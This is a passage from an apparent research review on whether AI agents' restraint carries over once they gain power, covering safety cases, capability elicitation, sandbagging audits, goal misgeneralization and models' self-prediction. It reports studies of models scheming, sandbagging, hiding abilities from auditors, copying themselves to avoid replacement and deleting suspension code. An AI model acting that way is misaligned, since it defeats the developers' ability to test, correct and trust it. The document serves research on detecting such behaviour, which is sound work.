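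*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AIs that pursue a fixed goal defined purely by outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and catastrophe results from the AI's competence. A robot with an untrained network would probably fall over, whereas a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world. The paper also shows that limiting an AI's capabilities by the right amount averts catastrophe and produces valuable results. To apply this, the railway's operators would need to know how likely the AI was, before it began to optimise, to choose the crash setting, which they could not learn while the switch was locked.

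## Does the argument prove too much about neural networks?

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into categories, such as "cat" and "not cat". Endlessly many rules fit the photographs it learned from, and those rules disagree about new photographs. People still rely on classifiers to label new photographs, and the labels are mostly right. Anyone who doubts an agent's restraint only because other goals fit the same record seems bound to doubt the classifier too.

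The argument applies to all of machine learning. Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples. If that made failure likely, neural networks would rarely work outside their training data, but they often work very well there. So the existence of many possible fits cannot by itself show that an agent's restraint will fail. A hopeful developer can also argue that restraint is another learned pattern and should carry over to new situations about as well as other patterns do.

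### Four-digit sums

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) supports the objection with an experiment by Caballero and colleagues, who trained a network to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems, and the network was trained on only 992 of them. Each answer is one of 19,999 numbers, so 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 functions get all 992 right, and almost all of those functions are wrong on almost all the other problems. The network still learned to solve problems that were not in its training set.

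Belrose and Pope cite work by Goldstein and colleagues showing that neural networks can represent functions that fit the training examples but fail on new ones. The researchers trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on others. These networks were almost perfect on the training examples but were right less than 53% of the time on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5% on new examples, even though bad networks lay close by in the space of possible weights. The training method must therefore have a strong inductive bias, which is a tendency to find some of the solutions that fit rather than others.

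### Counting goals

Belrose and Pope mainly criticize a style of reasoning that *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) defines roughly as follows: if a space holds many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Joe Carlsmith's earlier report *Scheming AIs* contains an example about schemers, AIs that behave well in training only to gain power later. On this argument, a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, whereas an honest AI needs a fairly specific one, so more of the possible AIs that score well are schemers. Other things equal, training should therefore produce a schemer.

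According to Belrose and Pope, the step from "more" to "likely" depends on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some. The principle works for the faces of a die, because people make dice to land on each face equally often, but not for the angles at which a die can come to rest, because a die almost never ends up balanced on a corner. By the same reasoning, a network trained on 992 sums would never learn to add. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

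Several commenters on the essay defend a corrected version of the argument, in which each goal counts in proportion to how readily training would produce it. Simpler functions correspond to more settings of the network's weights, so this version can correctly predict that a network learns addition. It might still predict a bad goal if the simplest goals that score well are not the ones people want. Another commenter replies that the prediction then depends entirely on how the goals are weighted, not on how many there are. For example, if a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, we can be confident that its bias is near 0.6, even though countless other values are possible.

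The reply about weights seems logically right to me, but nobody in the exchange has measured the weights. A similar gap appears in arguments that AIs with a wide range of goals would resist being switched off. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an AI may have several goals at once, and that respect for people's welfare could outweigh self-preservation. The arguments for resistance need premises about which goals AIs will have and how strongly they will hold them.

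The untested-regime argument concerns how much a clean record should change a developer's initial odds, while Belrose and Pope's evidence bears on what those initial odds should be. The argument does not rely on counting possible goals.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a goal apart from its patterns of behaviour. They argue that evolution never had to settle whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots, because it only had to produce frogs that behave correctly in the situations they are likely to meet. This is a good reason not to worry about differences that would never show in behaviour. It is less reassuring about an agent whose developers expect to give it a password next year, because the agent is likely to meet that situation and its training did not include it.

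A preference for simple solutions does not always favour restraint either, because which rule is simpler depends on what the network has already learned. Suppose the developer tells the fundraising agent to raise 100 units, but the agent trains under ceilings of 20, 40 and 60 and raises the full amount each time. Judged by those amounts alone, the simplest rule that fits is "raise whatever is available", which would take the agent past 100 if more were available. A rule that levels off at 100 is more complicated, and no run shows where it levels off. But if the network already has a well-developed habit of following instructions, stopping at 100 may be the simpler continuation.

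### What a language model has already read

Before a language model gets any reward for raising money, it learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing. That writing includes many stories about people who could gain by exceeding a limit, such as treasurers who could empty an account or generals who could march on the capital. Some of them held back and others did not. These stories describe the strong regime, even though the model has never acted in it.

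Carlsmith argues more generally that a model needs human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, just to predict text, and that this makes later training more likely to build the model's motives out of those concepts. He contrasts this with natural selection, which could not have made humans desire genetic fitness itself because they had no concept of it until recently.

Pretraining on human text weakens the comparison between an AI and a machine that has only ever seen sums up to 60, but it does not settle what the AI will do. The text describes both honest treasurers and embezzlers, and a network that predicts text well must be able to continue either one's diary. Later training rewards good conduct, but an honest treasurer and a patient embezzler both behave well while the account is locked. Pretraining is therefore evidence that the model can show restraint under temptation,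 but not that it will once the account is unlocked.

### Unfamiliar cats and slightly different honesty

Carlsmith compares a network choosing a picture that contains a cat with a network choosing an action that fits a common-sense reading of its instructions. Developers can train networks that do the first task well on unfamiliar pictures. These networks do not process pictures as people do, since alterations too small for people to notice can fool them, but they are reliable enough for many purposes. Carlsmith doubts that the second task is very different in principle, as long as the AI is not deliberately misleading its developers and they trained it on accurate examples. He complains that Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes seem to offer little more than the general worry that too many functions fit the data.

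Carlsmith makes a similar point about motives with "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but not everywhere. He compares this to two people, Bob and Sally, who both care about honesty but disagree about some outlandish hypothetical cases. Someone who trusts Sally to be honest in an unusual situation has no particular reason to expect Bob to lie there, though the difference between their concepts of honesty adds some uncertainty.

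He also distinguishes recognising an unfamiliar cat from producing the most catlike image possible. A search for the most catlike image will find whatever errors the network's concept contains, much as in Goodhart's curse. Recognising a cat doesn't require the concept to be as accurate. Carlsmith hopes that honesty can work as a filter, so that an AI rejects actions that involve lying and then chooses among the rest on other grounds.

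The filter's weak point is the agent's choice among the actions that pass it. An agent that badly wants money will search those actions for the most profitable one. If schmonesty permits some profitable lies that honesty forbids, the agent will tend to find them. Carlsmith calls this problem the "nearest unblocked neighbor" and thinks it is worst when an AI has a great many routes to power. The filter therefore becomes less safe as the agent's options multiply.

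Carlsmith also criticises some pessimists for treating strange behaviour in new situations as evidence that AI is hard to make safe, but not treating good behaviour there as evidence that it is easy. This criticism is fair, but only for situations in which an AI without the bound would have behaved differently.

### How an agent differs from a classifier

Knowing what restraint requires is different from being motivated by it, just as a con man can understand honesty at least as well as his victims do without being honest. Carlsmith accepts this distinction, citing the slogan "the genie knows but doesn't care". A test that asks an AI which actions are forbidden measures only its knowledge. This gap between knowledge and motivation doesn't arise for a cat classifier, because its only job is to give the right label.

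Experience also corrects an agent's mistakes about facts more readily than mistakes in its goals. If a fundraising agent misjudges how donors will respond to a letter, less money arrives than it predicted, and it can write a better letter next time. If the agent's goal is to raise 500 units when its developer wanted 100, everything goes as it predicted and it collects 500. No failed prediction prompts a change in the goal. Only somebody who compares the result with what the developer wanted can correct it, and by then the agent has already collected the money. Further experience can therefore make an agent more capable without bringing its goal closer to what the developer wanted.

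The required reliability also differs. A classifier that gets 98.5% of new photographs right makes 15 mistakes in every thousand, which may be acceptable in a photo album. If an agent meets 1,000 real opportunities for a serious theft and has an independent 99.9% chance of refusing each one, the chance that it steals at least once is 63%. To bring that down to 1%, its chance of refusing each time has to be about 99.999%. Carlsmith agrees that the standard for AIs that might destroy the world should be "radically higher" than for image models. But he adds that matching our confidence in a well-trained classifier would already answer the claim that an AI with strange motives is almost certain to fail.

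Finally, unlike a classifier, an AI that is waiting for a better opportunity has a stake in its test results. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out that almost any goal of such an AI would fit the training data. Belrose and Pope have an answer based on inductive bias. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it sees subtle signs that it is no longer in a test. They describe their account of these biases as brief, and it would not apply to an AI that hides nothing and just acquires new options.

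### The coin and the wall

In the best-known experiment on this question, from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to reach a coin. As Plaut recounts in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent eventually collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall, still jumping over gaps and avoiding enemies. Its skill had carried over to the new levels, but it had learned to pursue the wall. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*.

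The agent was a small network that had not been trained on human text, so the result is weak evidence of how often a language model would make such a mistake. It does show that training can produce an unintended goal without any deception, and that an agent can remain competent when conditions change but fail to pursue the intended goal.

A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay draws a more hopeful lesson from the same work, that the inductive bias was good enough once the data separated the two goals. The agent learned to seek the coin when it was placed elsewhere in only a couple of percent of training episodes, even though countless bizarre rules would also have fitted those episodes. But developers cannot add such episodes for a limit that no agent can yet exceed.

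Plaut and his collaborators tried having the agent notice its own uncertainty and ask a mentor to take over. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random. One of the two best methods was to ask with a fixed probability at every step, so that an agent stuck at the wall would eventually ask. Plaut acknowledges that this works only because running to the wall does no harm. If an agent quickly transferred all the donors' money, it would ask for help too late.

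### Narrow training with wide effects

Training a language model on one kind of act can change how it behaves in unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the assistant left security holes in its code without mentioning them. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Some of the misaligned answers recommended that AIs rule over people.

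The researchers also ran a control in which the user asked for the same flawed code for a security class, and that training did not have the same effect. The code was identical, so the results differed because the exchanges implied that the assistant was a helpful teacher in the control and a saboteur in the original experiment. This fits the idea that a model has learned many characters from human text and that later training strengthens one of them.

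Such broad effects could help or hurt restraint. If training an agent to refuse small frauds strengthens an honest character in it, the agent may also refuse large frauds that nobody has offered it. But a developer who trained a model only on code would hardly have expected it to give answers about AI ruling over people, so the effects of training can be broad without being predictable.

### Does trained restraint carry over?

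Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to use this breadth deliberately. They wanted models that are averse to risking money, in the hope that even a misaligned AI of this kind would rather take a modest payment for cooperating than gamble on rebellion. Their target was the utility function

*u*(*x*) = −e^(−0.01*x*),

where *x* is a sum in dollars. It always rises, but it flattens so quickly that it comes close to having a point of "enough". An agent with this function would take 40 dollars for certain over a coin flip for 100. It would even take 70 dollars over a coin flip for any sum at all, because *u*(70) is about −0.497, while a flip between nothing and unlimited wealth is worth −0.5.

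The researchers described this attitude in a list of first-person statements and put the list in a model's instructions. They then trained a copy without the list to respond to 960 open-ended situations as the instructed model would. They left out choices between two options with numerical probabilities, so that the main test's format would be unfamiliar. For comparison, they trained other copies directly on low-stakes questions in the test's format.

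Further tests changed the format again, for example by replacing numbers with words such as "likely" or by requiring the model to act through a tool. On two Qwen models, the best character-trained version chose the target option 90% and 95% of the time, averaged over four kinds of changed test. The directly trained versions chose it between 46% and 57% of the time. But on two Gemma models, the directly trained versions did as well or better. These figures somewhat overstate how well character training works, because they come from the best of twelve sets of statements.

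The models' mistakes are also informative. When Dhoot and colleagues removed the menu of options, the directly trained models often reused the answer template from their training and staked the whole budget on the gamble. The larger character-trained Gemma model was overcautious on every question near the point of indifference. Character training also made all four models favor immediate rewards more, an effect it was not meant to have.

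Dhoot and colleagues report that an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues found that risk aversion learned at low stakes partly carried over to astronomically high ones. This is an encouraging sign that a disposition can extend beyond its training examples. But the stakes were numbers in a question, and the models had no more power when the numbers were large.

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*. They trained agents to imitate either a teacher that followed safety rules or one that ignored them, then measured how far each agent's actions differed from its teacher's. In one experiment, a simulated quadcopter flew to a target, and the safe teacher avoided forbidden zones. In another, a small language model handled customer records, and the safe teacher took precautions such as notifying the user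 before saving personal information.

| Task and teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, ignoring safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Quadcopter, avoiding forbidden zones | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Customer records, ignoring safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Customer records, observing safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |

On familiar customer-record tasks the two teachers were about equally easy to imitate, but on new ones the agent with the safe teacher made much larger errors. Slutzky and colleagues suggest this is because safe behaviour depends on the task in a more complicated way. If a target moves slightly, a pilot who ignores obstacles turns slightly, but a careful pilot may have to fly around the other side of a forbidden zone. They prove that, for a simple class of control problems and under technical conditions, the best safe policy can change far more sharply with the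 task than the best unsafe one.

This evidence challenges the assumption that restraint should carry over as well as any other pattern, but it is limited. The language model had only about a billion weights. The agents learned only by imitation, and they faced new tasks without gaining new powers. An error was any difference from the teacher's behavior, which isn't necessarily a dangerous act.

Safety training meant for conversation may carry over especially badly to action. In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that a chatbot's harm lies in what it writes, whereas an agent's harm depends on whether the user authorised the action, so the same bank transfer can be a service or a theft. They conclude that training cannot build safe action into a model's weights.

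*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) supports the argument's premise better than its conclusion. Developers had already given all four of the tested models safety training, but the models scored poorly when they acted as agents on legitimate but risky requests. Further safety training for that setting improved their scores greatly, and 84% of the gain survived later helpfulness training, which the researchers had expected to undo it. Training can therefore give a model lasting habits of safer action, at least in the kind of situation the training covered.

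### Measuring the bias

A developer can measure inductive bias for a harmless limit. She could train 100 fundraising agents from different starting weights, all under a ceiling of 60, then raise the ceiling to 120 in a test account. If 95 stop at 100, she has good reason to expect that another agent trained the same way will stop there too. Some of the agents that stop could still be waiting, or their reluctance could only slightly outweigh the 20 extra units.

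To apply her figure to an act she cannot safely offer the model, she would have to assume that training affects both limits in the same way. The Qwen and Gemma results give reason to be cautious about that assumption, because the same training method ranked differently against other methods when only the model family changed.

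## Can developers rely on a system being unable to do harm?

A developer who cannot show that an agent would refuse a harmful act may still be able to show that the agent could not carry it out. Risk assessment separates the two. For any harmful act,

chance of harm = chance that the system can do it × chance that it does it if it can.

The first factor depends on capability and opportunity, and the second depends on propensity. The second can never exceed 1, so a developer who shows that the first is tiny has also shown that the risk is tiny, whatever the system's goals.

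Developers can set out such reasoning in a *safety case*, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that they are harder to write for AI. Designers specify what an aircraft will do before anyone builds it, whereas AI developers discover what a model can do only after training it. A claim that a model cannot do something therefore has to rest on tests.

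### The inability argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares an AI to a robber who might steal a diamond. We might think the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant who can't walk yet, because he is in jail, because he doesn't steal, or because the head of a security firm assures us that it is. The infant corresponds to an *inability argument*, in which developers argue that their system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if they removed every restriction on it.

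The argument has six steps:

1. A red team, a group that looks for ways to do harm, identifies strategies that the AI or its users could follow to cause a catastrophe.
2. The team designs safer "proxy tasks", chosen so that an AI that fails them could not carry out the strategies.
3. The AI fails the proxy tasks even after further training on them.
4. Such training reliably brings out whatever ability the AI has.
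5. The AI will still be unable to do the tasks after anything it learns, or any change people make to it, while it is in use.
6. The red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the AI and its users are.

Red teams need proxy tasks because asking an AI to make a real bioweapon would be dangerous. To find out whether an AI could support itself on the internet, for example, they might test whether it can open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small jobs.

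None of the six steps is a claim about what the AI wants. A developer who establishes all six does not have to decide whether the AI is bounded, deterred or waiting for a better moment, because it could not do the harm in any of these cases. The argument was attractive because nobody could reliably measure an AI's goals at the time. Companies built safety policies on the same idea by setting *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they would take further precautions. Clymer and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 commitment to secure a model's weights in specific ways if the model could survive and copy itself on the internet.

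The AI's goals do matter at step 4, however. Clymer and colleagues list several ways that training could fail to bring out an ability. There might be too few examples, or the AI might be able to do the task only by a method that the examples don't show. A sufficiently advanced AI might also resist the training on purpose to hide what it can do. A developer can rule out deliberate resistance in a simple system, but for an advanced one, the inability argument needs some assurance about the AI's motives.

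Progress outside the model can undermine steps 5 and 6. Somebody may find a better way to prompt the model or connect it to new software, and a firm may update a model that another company has built on. Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, which a developer can measure by testing easier versions of the dangerous task. If an AI fails even a much easier version, a modest improvement is unlikely to make it dangerous.

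### When the argument lapses

Clymer and colleagues thought inability arguments could provide strong evidence of safety but rated them weak in scalability, meaning they would not work for very capable systems. An AI that could do half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, could probably also make a profit and copy itself on the internet. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicted that early safety cases would rest on inability and that later ones would need other arguments, when the stakes would be higher.

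A developer's burden of proof rises abruptly as her systems become more capable. Suppose she will accept a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the period of use, an example figure from Clymer and colleagues. If her agent has a 0.05% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, it passes even if it would certainly cause one if able. If the next version has a 50% chance of being able, she has to show that the chance of its causing a catastrophe if able is below 0.2%.

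A system's inability to do harm protects people while it lasts, but it produces no evidence about whether the system would show restraint once it could do harm. An earlier agent's clean record can't provide that evidence if the agent was too weak to do harm.

One alternative is a *control argument*, which corresponds to the robber in jail. The developer argues that monitoring, isolation or other outside restrictions would stop the AI even if it tried to do harm. This also avoids any claim about the AI's goals, so it postpones the problem again. To argue that an AI would behave well without these restrictions, a developer has to show that it isn't waiting for a good opportunity to do harm and that its behaviour will carry over to new conditions. Clymer and colleagues expected this to require fundamental research advances.

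If developers can show that an AI is unable to do serious harm, they have time to study its dispositions when that research is safest. But they have to study them separately, because an AI can pass the inability tests without anyone examining its dispositions.

### Training as a test of ability

A model that fails a test may do much better with a different prompt. *Elicitation* is the attempt to bring out the most a model can do, usually by *fine-tuning* (further training, often on worked examples of the task).

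The amount of training a model needs to perform a task well indicates whether it already had the ability. If a man who claims to know no French can read a newspaper after one lesson, the lesson didn't teach him French. One worked example cannot teach a model to program either, so if its programs become much better after one, it already had the ability and was not using it. If it needs many thousands of examples, it probably lacked the ability and acquired it from the training.

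Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tested this method on models whose abilities they had deliberately hidden. They trained a capable model to answer as well as it could when a password appeared in the prompt, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password. They could measure the model's performance with the password, so they knew how much ability there was to recover.

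| What the researchers used for training | What they recovered without the password |
|---|---|
| One good example | Often most of the hidden performance, on tasks with long answers such as programming |
| A few hundred good examples | Most of the hidden performance on multiple-choice exam questions |
| Examples from a weaker model | Only part of it, however many examples they used |
| No good examples, only a score for each answer | Often most of it, if the locked model's answers were good enough to begin with |

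The amount of training needed to bring out an ability is not a perfect guide to whether the model already had it. The model already had the ability to answer the multiple-choice questions too, but needed hundreds of examples to show it. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a single-letter answer gives the model less to learn from than a whole program does, and is easier to memorise.

The last row describes reinforcement learning, which can work only if the model sometimes produces a good answer. When the locked model imitated a model that was very bad at mathematics, it rarely found a correct solution, so there was little to reward. This limit matters most for abilities beyond those of any human expert, because nobody could write examples for the model to learn from and developers would have to rely on scoring its answers.

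Training on examples from one locked area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, even when each area had a different password. But training on a kind of problem that the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the rest.

The value of the result depends on the test's sensitivity, which here is the share of hidden abilities that a little training brings out. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is hiding an ability, and that a model without the ability would fail again even after the training. A second failure lowers the 30% to about 2% if the sensitivity is 95%, but only to about 18% if poor training examples reduce the sensitivity to 50%.

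Elicitation can also change how a developer interprets a record of good behaviour. Suppose a fundraising agent has never forged an invoice, and a little training on a copy shows that it could have done so all along, so inability no longer explains its record. If it also had the opportunity and something to gain, it was already in the strong regime for small forgeries, and its refusals are some evidence of reluctance. That evidence is much weaker if the agent performed badly when asked to show what it could do, because an agent that hides its skill may also be hiding its intentions.

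### Models that underperform on purpose

*Sandbagging* is deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. Greenblatt and colleagues compare it to Volkswagen's concealment of its cars' high emissions. A developer might train a model to sandbag to deceive auditors, or a model might sandbag to serve its own goals.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging and underperformed unless a password was present. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A blue team of auditors had to work out which models were sandbagging.

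In the first phase, the blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train them. After 160 hours of work, it had classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labeling all three harmless models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, it could also train the models, and it classified two correctly, still worse than chance.

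Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on one correctly answered test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. The examples had to come from the test in question, since training on tests where a model was not sandbagging had no useful effect.

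A developer arguing that a model is unable to do harm only needs to know what the model can do, so removing any underperformance is enough. To judge the model's intentions, the developer would have to know whether it was underperforming deliberately, which the blue team could not reliably tell.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) says that fine-tuning is still the most widely used way to recover hidden abilities. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that directly altering a model's internal activity matched fine-tuning, recovering 94% to 101% of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models.

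These results come mainly from models that people trained or instructed to underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags because of its own goals. Greenblatt and colleagues found a hint of this in a small experiment. Most of their models learned a skill before learning to hide it, but the researchers also trained some small networks to hide the skill from the start. Unlocking it in those networks took two to four times as many examples. The number was still small, but neither kind of network was trying to resist.

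### A published inability case under review

In a 2025 safety case for using Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company, Google DeepMind argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers had not intended. The company claimed that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. The company's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the necessary abilities.

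Six outside reviewers then spent about four person-months examining the argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), they praise its clarity and the company's openness but dispute the theory and the evidence.

They object to the theory because severe harm may not require much stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated 2 billion dollars or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over 460 million dollars. Neither case involved concealment. Only the CrowdStrike failure clearly meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which includes losses above 1 billion dollars, but one example is enough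 to challenge the claim that severe harm always requires substantial stealth.

The reviewers also judged the tests to be moderate evidence that the model could not reliably do the particular tasks set, but only weak evidence for what the company wanted to conclude, that the model lacked the corresponding abilities in real use. The company had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging. It was also unclear what tools or accumulated information the model would have in practice, and either could make it more capable than it was in the tests.

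Another objection is that the conclusion may not last. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment, with an alert threshold for each. If a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that any model it develops before the next round of tests will stay below the corresponding critical level. But situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a model more useful. The reviewers point out that the company is therefore working to create many of the abilities that its argument requires models to lack. They want a safety case to state what observations would invalidate it.

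Their standards may be too strict for this document, since they could not tell whether the company had used it to decide on deployment or published it only as research. They also say that the document's gaps reflect the state of the field. But their objection to inferring inability from behaviour alone applies to any company that relies on behavioural tests for a high-stakes decision.

Some of the reviewers later used the same case in an exercise about an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such customers would benefit from safety cases for the underlying models, which they could use to build their own control arguments. AI developers do not currently supply these safety cases. One difficulty the paper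 considers is that an AI's abilities may grow during the period a safety claim is meant to cover.

### Measuring tendencies instead

Once a system is able to do harm, a developer has to estimate the second factor, the chance that it would. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues offer a way to measure tendencies on a common scale, using the ideal band described earlier. If *θ* is a model's propensity and a question's band runs from *l* to *u*, the chance of a correct answer is

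*P* = *A* × σ(*a*(*θ* − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − *θ*)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, *a* sets how sharply success falls at the edges, and *A* makes the highest chance equal to 1. The researchers find the value of *θ* that best fits a model's answers to many questions with different bands.

Suppose a model has to choose the pot with more money in it. If a red pot holds 100 dollars and a blue one holds 101, even a slight preference for red may lead the model to choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds 200 dollars, only a strong preference will. Varying the difference between the amounts shows how strong the preference is, just as varying the gain from forgery shows how reluctant an agent is to forge.

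The researchers tested twelve models on four tendencies:

- preferring red or blue
- avoiding or seeking risk
- preferring company or solitude
- answering beyond one's knowledge or holding back when unsure

They gave each model instructions that pushed it towards one end of a scale from −3 to +3, and also tested it without any. In most cases, the correlation between the instructions and the measured propensity was 0.9 or more. Exceptions included GPT-4o on company and solitude, at 0.60. Models also differed without instructions, and Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk, close to the reckless end of the scale.

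To test whether these measurements were useful, the researchers trained a program to predict which questions a model would answer correctly. They scored it by the chance that it would rank a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. On 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text, the program scored about 0.68 on average when it used only information about the model's ability. Adding information about the model's tendency to answer beyond its knowledge raised the score by about 0.02.

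They repeated the comparison on six existing tests not designed to measure propensities. Adding propensities made no clear difference when the program had already seen other questions from the same tests. When it predicted results on a test it had never seen, adding them raised its score by 0.019 on average, with improvements for ten of the twelve models.

These gains are small, but they suggest that a propensity measured on one set of questions can help predict behaviour on another. The researchers expect propensities to matter more for agents that work on long tasks or deal with people. Their experiments varied the questions and the instructions, but not what the models had the power to do. Instructions also moved most of the scores easily, so restraint measured this way under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

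## Can a system say what it would do with more power?

The most direct way to find out whether an agent would stop at 100 is to ask it. A question costs almost nothing, and it gives the agent no new money or access. But the answer is a good forecast only if three things are true:

1. The model can predict what it would do in the situation described.
2. It reports that prediction honestly.
3. The prediction still holds for the system that eventually gets the power, which may be a later, retrained version in a situation no version has met.

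Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the first two conditions the *knowledge* and *transmission* assumptions. A patient embezzler meets the first but not the second, because he knows what he plans to do and hides it. The third condition can fail even if the system is honest. The AI in *Context disaster* that deletes its suspension code could sincerely have said beforehand that it would not, because it had not yet seen a reason to.

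The third condition is easier to meet if the agent only receives a password, because the same weights that produced its answer will be running when it has the password. If developers retrain the model before giving it more power, it has to predict how the training will change its successor, and it has no obvious advantage over an outside observer in predicting that.

### From answers to actions

Many safety tests already rely on models' answers to questions. In a questionnaire-style assessment, a model is given a short hypothetical situation and answers what it would do, usually by picking from a list. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that such answers can measure the safety of agents only under two assumptions. The first, *scaffold-generalization*, is that a model's answers carry over to its behaviour inside a scaffold, the software that gives an agent information, tools and memory.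 The second, *situation-generalization*, is that its behaviour carries over to the many real situations it might meet.

They illustrate the first assumption with a model that works inside an AI company. In the questionnaire, the model reads that it will be replaced tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it has to answer whether it would. A real agent in that position would see lunch plans, a fire safety policy, a list of files and a cheerful email about an upgrade. It would have to work out for itself that it was about to be replaced and that it could copy itself, and nobody would give it two answers to choose from.

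Agents differ from models answering questionnaires in what they read and what they can do. They also get feedback over many steps, and their scaffolds help them plan and remember. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence that these differences matter. For example, models that usually refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry out the same requests when run as agents. Small changes in wording also alter models' answers, and if a model gives contradictory answers to two descriptions of the same situation, at least one of them must be wrong.

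Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a few questions are not enough to show that an agent is safe, although a few tests are enough for a car. A car behaves much the same way in many situations, but nobody can assume this of an agent. A few serious lapses would also be enough to make an agent unsafe.

Training seems unlikely to teach a model to predict its own behaviour. The text it first learns from contains no record of that behaviour, because people wrote the text before the model existed, and later training does little to reward self-prediction. A short description of a situation also fits many real situations, so an accurate answer would have to give probabilities for what the model might do, including the rare cases in which it does something catastrophic.

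Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe their case as preliminary and accept that questionnaires may be valid for some risks from chatbots. They also suggest checking a safety test by trying it on models that researchers have deliberately trained to have a dangerous tendency. If the test misses that tendency, it should not reassure anyone about a model whose tendencies are unknown.

### Do models know their own habits?

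*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with how they behaved when tested. It used nine existing tests and twelve model set-ups from six companies, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning separately. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back. The rate varies by school subject, so the researchers could check whether a model could predict the subjects in which it was most likely to give way.

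They scored each prediction method by how well its predictions correlated with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" to test whether a model's answers reflected knowledge of itself or just of AI systems.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
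| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked the same about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, shown its own past results | 0.19 |
| A different model, shown the same past results | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions and asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
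| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Models described their own behaviour more accurately when they had more information. But even when they saw the exact questions, their answers about themselves matched other models' behaviour (0.25) almost as well as their own (0.27). They seemed to be describing a typical AI assistant.

Models behaved nearly alike on a test of school knowledge, which left little difference between them for self-reports to predict. But they differed greatly on two tests of how agents follow policies, and their self-reports still correlated with their behaviour at only 0.01 and 0.08. The most advanced models' self-reports were not detectably better than those of smaller ones, although the data could not rule out a slight improvement.

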